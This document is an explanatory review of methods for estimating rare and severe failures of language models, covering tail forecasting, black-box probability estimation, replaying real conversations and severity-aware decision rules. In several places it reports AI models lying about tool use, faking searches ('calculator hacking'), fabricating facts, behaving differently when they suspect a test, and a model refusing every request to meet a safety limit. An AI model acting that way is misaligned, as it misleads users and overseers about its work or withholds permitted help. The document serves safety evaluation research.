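The judge's mistakes also matter more for rare events. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, and more efficient sampling doesn't correct this. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only small models that answer a single message without extended reasoning.

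### Forecasting the worst prompt

In an earlier paper, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast rare behaviors from small samples of prompts. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observed values to values not yet observed.

Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a test have more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and 0.1% have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in that chance. If this pattern continues, one prompt in a million has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably contain none with a chance close to 1%, but a service with a million users could receive such a prompt within a day.

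The forecast corrects for the gap between the size of a test and the size of a deployment. It is reliable only if the pattern continues, and the pattern must stop somewhere because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The forecast also needs the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that sampling to estimate this took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. That probability is lower than the probability of any harmful answer, often much lower, because a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. The estimates of Angell and colleagues could replace that proxy.

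The tail in this forecast is made up of probabilities, so the "worst" prompt is the one most likely to produce a harmful answer. That answer may do far less damage than a harmful answer to a prompt that rarely produces one.

### RareTrap

A method called RareTrap estimates the probability of extreme behavior without access to a model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each of the events F₁, F₂ and F₃ is a more extreme version of the one before, then

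P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂).

The tester starts with 1,000 random prompts, scores the answers and keeps the 100 prompts with the most extreme answers. The least extreme of those 100 answers sets the cut-off. The tester then makes small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as extreme as the cut-off, until there are again 1,000 prompts, all from the top 10%. The tester repeats the procedure with a higher cut-off each time, and the estimated probability that a random prompt reaches the cut-off falls by a factor of ten each round.

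In one run, the researchers estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to a short prompt.

| Length of the answer, in tokens | Estimated share of prompts that reach it |
|---|---|
| 878 | 10% |
| 1,719 | 1% |
| 8,118 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.03% |

The run used 3,700 answers. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one answer of 20,000 tokens, too few for a useful estimate.

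An estimate of expected harm needs a table of this kind because it shows how quickly the probability falls as the size grows. Between 878 and 1,719 tokens, the probability falls as fast as a power law with a tail index of about 3.4. The index drops to about 1.5 over the next step and 1.2 over the last. The tail becomes heavier further out, perhaps because an answer that has started to repeat itself tends to run on until something stops it. These indices come from one run and are rough, but a random test of the same size would provide almost no information about the last step.

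Eshra and colleagues use the word "severity" for the length of an answer or the amount of repetition in it. Long answers cost the provider money, but the tester's maximum answer length caps that cost. The experiments don't measure harm to users. The method could in principle work with a score in dollars, if somebody could assign one to each answer and if moderately harmful answers led towards very harmful ones. If an agent behaves normally on every prompt except the few on which it deletes a company's backup, all 1,000 initial scores are zero, and the tester can't use them to tell which prompts are closer to the harmful ones.

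The probabilities also depend heavily on the prompts. RareTrap uses another language model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, so the prompts don't look much like what people write. With one helper model, 54.5% of prompts made Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B generate more than 20,000 tokens; with another, 0.93% did. The researchers say that their results are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in only four set-ups. The two methods agreed in those set-ups, but the researchers make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

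Red teaming can find extreme failures but does not show how probable they are. RareTrap assigns a probability to each level, though only for its own artificial prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has worked on the opposite problem, obtaining a test that resembles real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of answers showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the results with the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million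 conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Kind of misbehavior | Forecast | Rate of the previous model | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
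| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often behaviors would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5.

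The simulation beat OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. A developer does not know before release which categories those will be, but a forecast of a large change is at least a reason to investigate.

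The simulation also reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they suspect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly 100% of the material in traditional evaluations. For coding agents, whose actions depend on files and networks, the researchers had another model imitate the tool responses. With enough background information, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

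The comparison with real traffic does not test the grader, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the rate after release. If it consistently missed a kind of failure, both figures would leave out that failure, and the forecast would still look accurate.

OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behavior just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The researchers assumed that their search would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 answers from real traffic, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. A new kind at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, so it would be very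 unlikely to appear fewer than ten times.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which means oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. OpenAI says traditional evaluations remain better for rare, highly severe risks.

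The 20 categories separate kinds of misbehavior but do not measure how much harm each instance does. In the results for GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were about 70 times as common as extremism. To estimate the expected harm of either, an analyst would need its mean severity from another source.

### A check with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) makes the same kind of prediction from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last answer in about 100,000 conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real traffic. In 95% of cases the prediction was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that predictions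 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

The rates span four orders of magnitude, so predictions that are off by a factor of 11 can still separate common failures from rare ones. For six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and two-thirds of the conversations had at most two messages from the user. With 100,000 conversations, a single failure corresponds to a rate of 1 in 100,000, but by the rule of three, a failure needs a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing.

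Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the public prompts, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models with results from both methods, the ranking almost perfectly matched that of Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for provoking dangerous behavior such as deception and sabotage of oversight. One explanation is that behavior in ordinary chats is informative about high-stakes behavior. A more cautious explanation, which they also offer, is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common failures such as invented facts and excessive compliance. If so, even a test designed for severe behavior can produce an average that provides little information about it.

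This check now lets outsiders estimate some failure rates themselves. It covers the same kind of categories as OpenAI's private study and gives no more information about severity.

### Expected harm with a precise failure rate

Suppose one of these methods measured a customer-service system's failure rate almost perfectly, at 1 in 10,000, and the failures in the test cost $10 on average. The estimated expected harm is a tenth of a cent per use. Suppose the system also makes a $1 million mistake once in 10 million uses. The failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.01001%, a change that none of the methods could detect. Expected harm rises about a hundredfold, from a tenth of a cent to about 10 cents per use.

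Finding more failures helps if the analyst records how severe they are. Model B fails in 0.1% of uses, so a random test needs a million cases to find 1,000 failures, while a targeted test in which half the cases fail needs only 2,000. With 1,000 failures and the right weights, the analyst could estimate the failure rate to within a few percent. By Newman's formula, the standard error of the tail index would fall from 0.35 with ten failures to about 0.035. The 95% interval for the index would run from about 1.03 to 1.17, so expected harm would be between 0.007 and 0.03 per use. Model A's expected harm of 0.01 falls within that range, so the analyst still could not tell which model does less harm, even under the favorable assumption that severity follows an exact Pareto distribution.

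Importance weights are also needed when estimating severity. If a tester provokes 1,000 failures and averages their severity, the result may be much higher or lower than the mean severity of the failures users will encounter. Replacing cᵢ with the severity Sᵢ of each case in the importance sampling formula gives an estimate of expected harm.

This could work very well for Model B. If the tester could draw failures from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.1 instead of 1.1, the weight of a failure of severity x would be 11/x. Weight times severity would then be exactly 11 for every failure, so a single draw would give the correct mean. But the tester would have to be able to produce failures of any chosen severity and know how probable each one is in real use, which would mean already knowing the tail.

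Choosing prompts carefully cannot make the variance of an estimate of expected harm finite when severity has infinite variance even for a fixed prompt. The same wrong answer about a drug dose may harm nobody, or it may harm thousands of patients if a hospital copies it into its guidelines, and the tester does not control which happens. Uesato and colleagues derive the best choice of starting conditions for outcomes of 0 or 1 and leave the general case open.

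## Measures and decision rules that take severity into account

Better sampling can give a precise estimate of how often a system fails and still leave the mean severity of its failures almost unknown. Analysts can still account for severity in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they depend on the unobserved part of the tail.

### Models of expected harm

The most direct approach is to estimate expected harm, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does by multiplying attempts, success probability and harm per success. Its worked example assumes that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI. In the central calculation, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year.

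The paper compares this with $1 billion, the property damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under a California law. To keep the added harm below that level, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. The 1.5% depends directly on the $500 billion estimate, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted access would be about 7% at the low end of that interval and 0.7% at the high end.

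In the central calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and, for all but the most skilled attackers, their chance of success, while harm per success stays fixed. But a heavy tail would be in harm per success, and any percentage error there causes the same percentage error in expected harm. If an analyst estimates harm per success by averaging 100 past incidents and the tail index α is 1.2, the typical estimate is a third too low.

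The model also uses a single central value for each factor. Suppose an analyst's central estimate of the harm per success is $1 million, with a 90% interval from $100,000 to $10 million. If that uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is $2.7 million, so using the central value understates expected harm by a factor of 2.7. The paper recommends carrying ranges through the calculation but leaves that step for later work.

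They are careful about how much the numbers can support. They chose the split of the $500 billion among ten types of attack so that it would add up, and the effects of restricting access are their own assumptions. They count no benefit from AI to defenders. They hold firmly to only one conclusion, that public access exceeds the $1 billion benchmark across the whole interval. They judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to estimate attempts or harm, so the method gives no number for a field in which the historical record suggests a very heavy tail.

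*FUSE* computes a similar product for the answers of 12 commercial models to 200 chemistry and biology questions, with severity scored out of 100.

| Model | Questions answered | Mean severity of answers | Expected harm per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 75.7 | 58.3 |

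GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same expected harm, but the DeepSeek model answers fewer questions and its answers are more severe. Reporting the factors separately also helps in interpreting the result for Claude Opus 4.5, which looks safest. It left 23% of questions unanswered, but it refused only 3.5%. The other 19.5% got empty responses, probably because of a filter outside the model. If those questions had received answers of average severity, expected harm would be 73.0, higher than for the other three models.

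The severity scores range only from 69 to 78 across the 12 models, so the ranking by expected harm almost entirely follows the compliance rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of the chemistry test questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and GPT-5.5 answered 79.5%, yet their severity scores differ by only three points. The scale probably misses much of the difference in what their answers would help someone do. Three human experts scored a sample of answers about 18 points lower than the language model that served as judge did. *FUSE* acknowledges that the product is a true expectation only if each point on the scale stands for the same amount of harm.

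### Ordinal scales

Many assessments rate severity on levels such as 1 to 5 because nobody can put a credible number on the harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) defends this choice on the grounds that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary. It cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database have rated the same incident differently.

The drawback is that an average level assumes equal steps between the levels, and a different spacing can reverse the order of two systems.

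Some comparisons between systems hold however the severity levels are spaced. If one system has no more failures than another at or above each level, it does no more harm under any scale that keeps the levels in order. An analyst can check this by adding up the failure counts from the most severe level down. These are the counts from the agent test in which Owiredu-Ashley graded 50 episodes with spotlighting and 50 without, each from 0 to 6.

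| Episodes at or above | No defense | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 35 | 31 |
| Level 4 | 31 | 27 |
| Level 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Level 6 | 1 | 2 |

Spotlighting is better at levels 3 and 4 and worse at levels 5 and 6, so the counts alone can't show which arrangement did less harm. They do show at which levels each arrangement is better, which an average level would hide.

Vei and colleagues summarize severity ratings with a measure of how concentrated they are, and they check it against the Criticality Index, an older measure based on average ranks. Measures of this kind can reintroduce the assumption that levels are equally spaced without the analyst noticing. For example, adding up the shares of incidents at or below each level of a K-level scale seems to use only the order of the levels, but the sum always equals K + 1 minus the average level, which treats the levels as equally spaced.

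Ordinal measures are stable under a heavy tail because they don't depend on how severe the worst failures are. If every failure at the top severity level became 1,000 times worse, the measures would stay the same.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. The loss at which that fraction begins, here the 95th percentile, is the value at risk. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the mean, the value at risk and CVaR as weighted averages of the percentiles of a loss. The mean weights all percentiles equally, the value at risk uses only one, and CVaR uses all those above that one.

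For a Pareto distribution, the values above any threshold K follow a Pareto distribution with the same α and a minimum of K. Their mean is therefore

CVaR = α/(α − 1) × value at risk,

and it is infinite when α is 1 or less. This is the same factor by which expected harm exceeds the probability of a disaster multiplied by the disaster threshold.

| Tail index α | 95th percentile of severity | CVaR of the worst 5% of failures | Unseen share of the CVaR after 1,000 failures |
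|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 7% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 22 | 27% |
| 1.1 | 15 | 168 | 70% |
| 1 | 20 | infinite | not defined |

The last column shows that CVaR has the same problem as the mean. The worst 5% of 1,000 failures is 50 failures, so their average is about as unreliable as an ordinary average of 50 failures. At α = 1.1, the unseen share is 70% for CVaR and 53% for the mean. The 95th percentile is much easier to estimate, with a standard error of about 13% for 1,000 failures at α = 1.1. But the percentile would be the same if the failures above it were a thousand times worse.

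CVaR also depends on the fraction of uses it covers. Models A and B both fail in fewer than 5% of uses, so the worst 5% includes all their failures and many harmless uses. The CVaR is then 20 times expected harm, 0.2 for Model A and 0.22 for Model B, and adds no information beyond expected harm. In the worst 1 in 10,000 uses, average harm is 1 unit for Model A and 89 for Model B. A CVaR for a system that rarely fails therefore has to use a fraction smaller than the failure rate or cover only failures.

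*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them also among the 11 tested, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers converted each score h into −log(1 − h), with a tiny constant to avoid the logarithm of zero, and added up the four results. A model's CVaR is the average of this total over its worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

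| Model | Mean score | CVaR of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.74 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

The published results do not support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same mean, and their CVaRs differ by 8%. No other pair with similar means comes close to a twofold difference in CVaR. Ranking all 11 models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by mean, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. The highest mean is 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

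Abhishek and colleagues propose a decision rule that excludes any model with a CVaR above a stated tolerance. A tolerance of 4 would admit five of the 11 models, the same five as a limit of 0.6 on the mean. The rule could matter a great deal for systems with rare, extreme failures, but none of the models tested had a CVaR and mean that clearly disagreed.

One reason may be that the scores leave little room for extremes. They are judges' ratings, and the researchers treat only their order as meaningful, so averaging the worst 45 has the same problem as averaging levels. The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, but by an arbitrary amount. Raising one rating from 0.99 to 1 increases its contribution from 4.6 to 13.8, and the 13.8 depends only on the constant the researchers added.

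Chen and colleagues go further and use CVaR to control what a model shows to users. The system generates several answers to a prompt, and an automatic scorer removes those it rates as too toxic. The researchers use a sample of human ratings to set the cut-off so that the CVaR of human-rated toxicity stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. The proof assumes that ratings lie between fixed bounds, which is reasonable for ratings. It would not apply to harm in dollars without a known maximum, because no valid upper limit on the mean is possible in that case. The researchers also warn against excessive caution, since a model can meet any limit by refusing every request, and a stricter limit than necessary makes the model more expensive to run.

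### Frequency–consequence curves

In 1967 the British safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed judging nuclear reactors on a chart with the size of a radioactive release on one axis and its probability on the other. A line on the chart marked the highest acceptable probability for each size of release, and larger releases had to be less likely. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick generalized the idea in 1981, defining risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They objected to reducing the answers to probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent small loss can have the same product.

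A frequency–consequence curve gives, for each level of harm, how often a system causes at least that much. These are the expected numbers for a million uses of each model.

| Severity of at least | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 units | 0 | 79 |
| 100 units | 0 | 6 |
| 1,000 units | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 units | 0 | 0.04 |

The failure rate is the top row, and expected harm is the area under the curve when plotted on linear axes. The table therefore contains both measures, along with a difference between the models that neither measure reveals. Someone who can absorb many small losses but not one large loss would choose Model A, even if the expected harms were identical.

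Each point on the curve is an ordinary failure rate, with "failure" redefined as harm above a certain level. The usual confidence limits for a rate therefore apply to every point, however heavy the tail is. If a test of 10,000 uses finds no failures above 10 units, their rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to failures above 1,000 units or above a billion. This upper limit never falls to zero, so the area under it is infinite unless something caps the harm.

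A regulator who draws an acceptance line has to choose how steeply the permitted frequency falls as harm increases. If it falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in harm, every tenfold band of severity can contribute the same amount to expected harm. The total then grows without limit as higher bands are added, even though the line restricts frequency at every severity. This line corresponds to a tail index of 1. If the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold instead, each band can contribute only a tenth as much as the one below, and the total stays finite.

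### Limits and thresholds that do not need the mean

Some decision rules don't require an estimate of the mean. The strongest is an enforced limit on the harm from a single failure, which also makes the mean possible to estimate. A limit on the number of uses is weaker because it only makes the worst possible failure less likely, without reducing its severity. Model B has a 39% chance of at least one failure above 1,000 units over a million uses, and a 5% chance over 100,000 uses.

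Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so in principle someone has to estimate the mean additional harm before applying it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* classifies company thresholds in this way and proposes a common one based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it can complete the whole attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while the earlier models in the comparison never did.

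According to the paper, this threshold would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. That is the threshold's main advantage under a heavy tail, because ten attempts can show that a capability exists but could never show the mean harm from its use.

The proposed statistical rule is less cautious than it appears. The threshold applies when the lower confidence limit on the completion rate is above zero, a condition meant to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the method used, one success is enough to put the lower limit above zero. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of 0.25%. The rule can also miss a substantial completion rate, because no successes in ten attempts is consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

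California's law and New York's RAISE Act also use thresholds, defining catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An event that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 million both count as catastrophic. A threshold is enough to decide which risks a developer must address, but it does not show how much effort each deserves.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

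The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the European Union's voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, those the Act regards as posing systemic risk, as the chairs who led the drafting explain in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

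The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate both factors in expected harm, "the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk" (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers first model how each risk scenario might unfold after release, then use those models, test results and monitoring to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they have identified. The law firm BCLP adds that developers must set criteria for which risks are acceptable and submit a report before putting a model on the market.

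The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a developer could describe a risk only as "unlikely" and "severe", and a reader could not calculate expected harm from that. The requirement is still an improvement on a failure rate alone, and AI Frontiers considers it a major advance on what companies had been doing. A developer that gave numbers for several scenarios of different severity would produce a rough frequency–consequence curve. A single pair of numbers for each risk would give only one point on that curve, and if severity is heavy-tailed, that point could be far from the harm that matters most.

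### Whether yes/no forecasts are useful

An estimate that a risk is "1% likely" gives the probability of a yes/no event. Taleb argues that such probabilities are a poor guide to decisions when the size of the outcome varies widely. In an example from his 2019 paper, a trader expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. If the market has, say, a 90% chance of rising by 1 point and a 10% chance of falling by 20, it will probably rise, but the average change is a loss of 1.1 points, so the bet makes sense.

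The same reasoning applies to disasters. Psychologists often find that people overestimate the probabilities of rare events and conclude that they overestimate the risks. Taleb replies that a person can overestimate the probability of an event and still underestimate the expected loss from it. For example, someone who thinks Model B's failures above 100 units are twice as common as they are, but counts each as 100 units, would underestimate the expected harm from them by a factor of 5.5. Taleb concludes that "payoff swamps probability", as his 2020 book puts it, so being good at forecasting yes/no events does not imply good performance when losses have no fixed size.

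In 2022, Taleb and co-authors extended the criticism to "superforecasting", psychologist Philip Tetlock's research program built around forecasting tournaments. They called it a masquerade that used sports-like contests to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to assess such risks. The US intelligence community sponsored them to improve its analysts' judgments about near-term events. The organizers chose questions that would resolve soon, to give forecasters quick feedback, and kept the probabilities between about 10% and 90%, to avoid questions that were too easy or too hard. Over more than 400 questions in four years, the program's forecasts had error scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

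Tetlock and colleagues describe the two programs as complementary. Unless a warning system gets better at telling real threats from false ones, it can catch more real threats only by raising more false alarms. In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches half of the real threats raises a false alarm in 31% of the other cases, compared with 16% for a superforecaster who catches the same share. Better forecasting improves this trade-off, and Taleb's program concerns how many false alarms to accept when a missed threat could be ruinous.

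They expect the benefits of their training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they concede that nobody has tested whether their methods produce teams that can judge extreme risks. They also accept that estimating such risks requires forecasting the whole range of outcomes and using different scoring rules.

Tetlock and colleagues object mainly to rules that try to do without probabilities. A strict precautionary rule would ban any technology for which someone can describe a catastrophic scenario, and they give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. Taleb and his co-authors do not want a rule this strict, and limit their precautionary argument to systemic risks that multiply and have fat tails. But someone then has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to count, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that this is an implicit judgment of probability.

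Both sides have a point, and the frequency–consequence curve shows how their methods could be combined. Forecasters could answer a series of yes/no questions about whether a failure will cause more than 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units of harm. Their answers would trace the curve, which a single question about a "disaster" cannot do. Taleb points out that reproducing an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes/no bets. With α = 1.1, questions up to a million units would still leave out 25% of the mean severity. Small errors in the answers can also greatly change the estimated mean. At α = 1.1, a failure above 100 units has a 7.9% chance of exceeding 1,000. A forecaster who said 10% would be only slightly wrong, but that answer implies α = 1 and an infinite mean. Few people can tell 8% from 10% for events they have never seen. The forecasts would still be useful for ranking scenarios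 and setting limits, neither of which requires the mean.

### What it costs to ignore the mean

Rules based only on extreme outcomes can also increase expected harm. Suppose Model B's tail index is 1.2, so that its expected harm in a million uses is 6,000 units, compared with 10,000 for Model A. Choosing the model with the milder worst case would mean using Model A and accepting 4,000 extra units of expected harm. This may be reasonable if a single large loss would be ruinous, because a company's earlier gains can't undo a bankruptcy. But when the same total harm is spread in small amounts over many people, the extra 4,000 units bring no obvious benefit to anyone.

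The same effect appears in the cybercrime estimates, where $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion in added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and mass-produced malware. Hardly any of these attacks would individually approach the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so a regulator who considered only catastrophes would overlook 73% of the estimated harm. The estimate is rough, and the authors say that the large share of common attacks follows from their own choices, but common attacks could well account for most of the harm in an accurate estimate too. Ordinary failures and catastrophes may need separate rules, based mainly on expected harm for ordinary failures and on enforced limits for catastrophes.

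### What a report on Model B could state

Suppose a tester sets 10 units as the threshold for a serious failure, then runs Model B on 10,000 uses and finds the ten typical failures, with severities from 1 to 8.1 units and an average of 2.6. A report could state the following.

| Quantity | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.18%) | test cases are independent and resemble real use |
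| Rate of failures above 10 units | none observed; below 0.03% with 95% confidence | the same |
| Expected harm per use, lower limit | 0.0008 with 90% confidence | the same |
| Expected harm per use, upper limit | 0.047 with 90% confidence | the same, and no failure can exceed 100 units |
| Expected harm per use if severity is Pareto | 0.003 at α = 1.5; 0.006 at α = 1.2; 0.011 at α = 1.1; infinite at α = 1 or below | the same, and the tail continues as far as the harm does |

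The lower limit is the product of the lower limits on the failure rate and the mean severity. The upper limit uses the highest rates consistent with the test, and counts every failure above 10 units as 100 units and every milder one as 10. Both are crude, but neither requires the tester to guess the shape of the tail. The figures in the last row do require that guess, and ten failures are too few to determine which figure is right.

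Model A's expected harm of 0.01 per use lies between the two limits, so this test can't show which model does less harm. A developer could make Model B the safer model by enforcing a cap of 100 units on the harm from each failure. Without that cap, which model is safer depends on a tail index that even a million uses would not be enough to determine.
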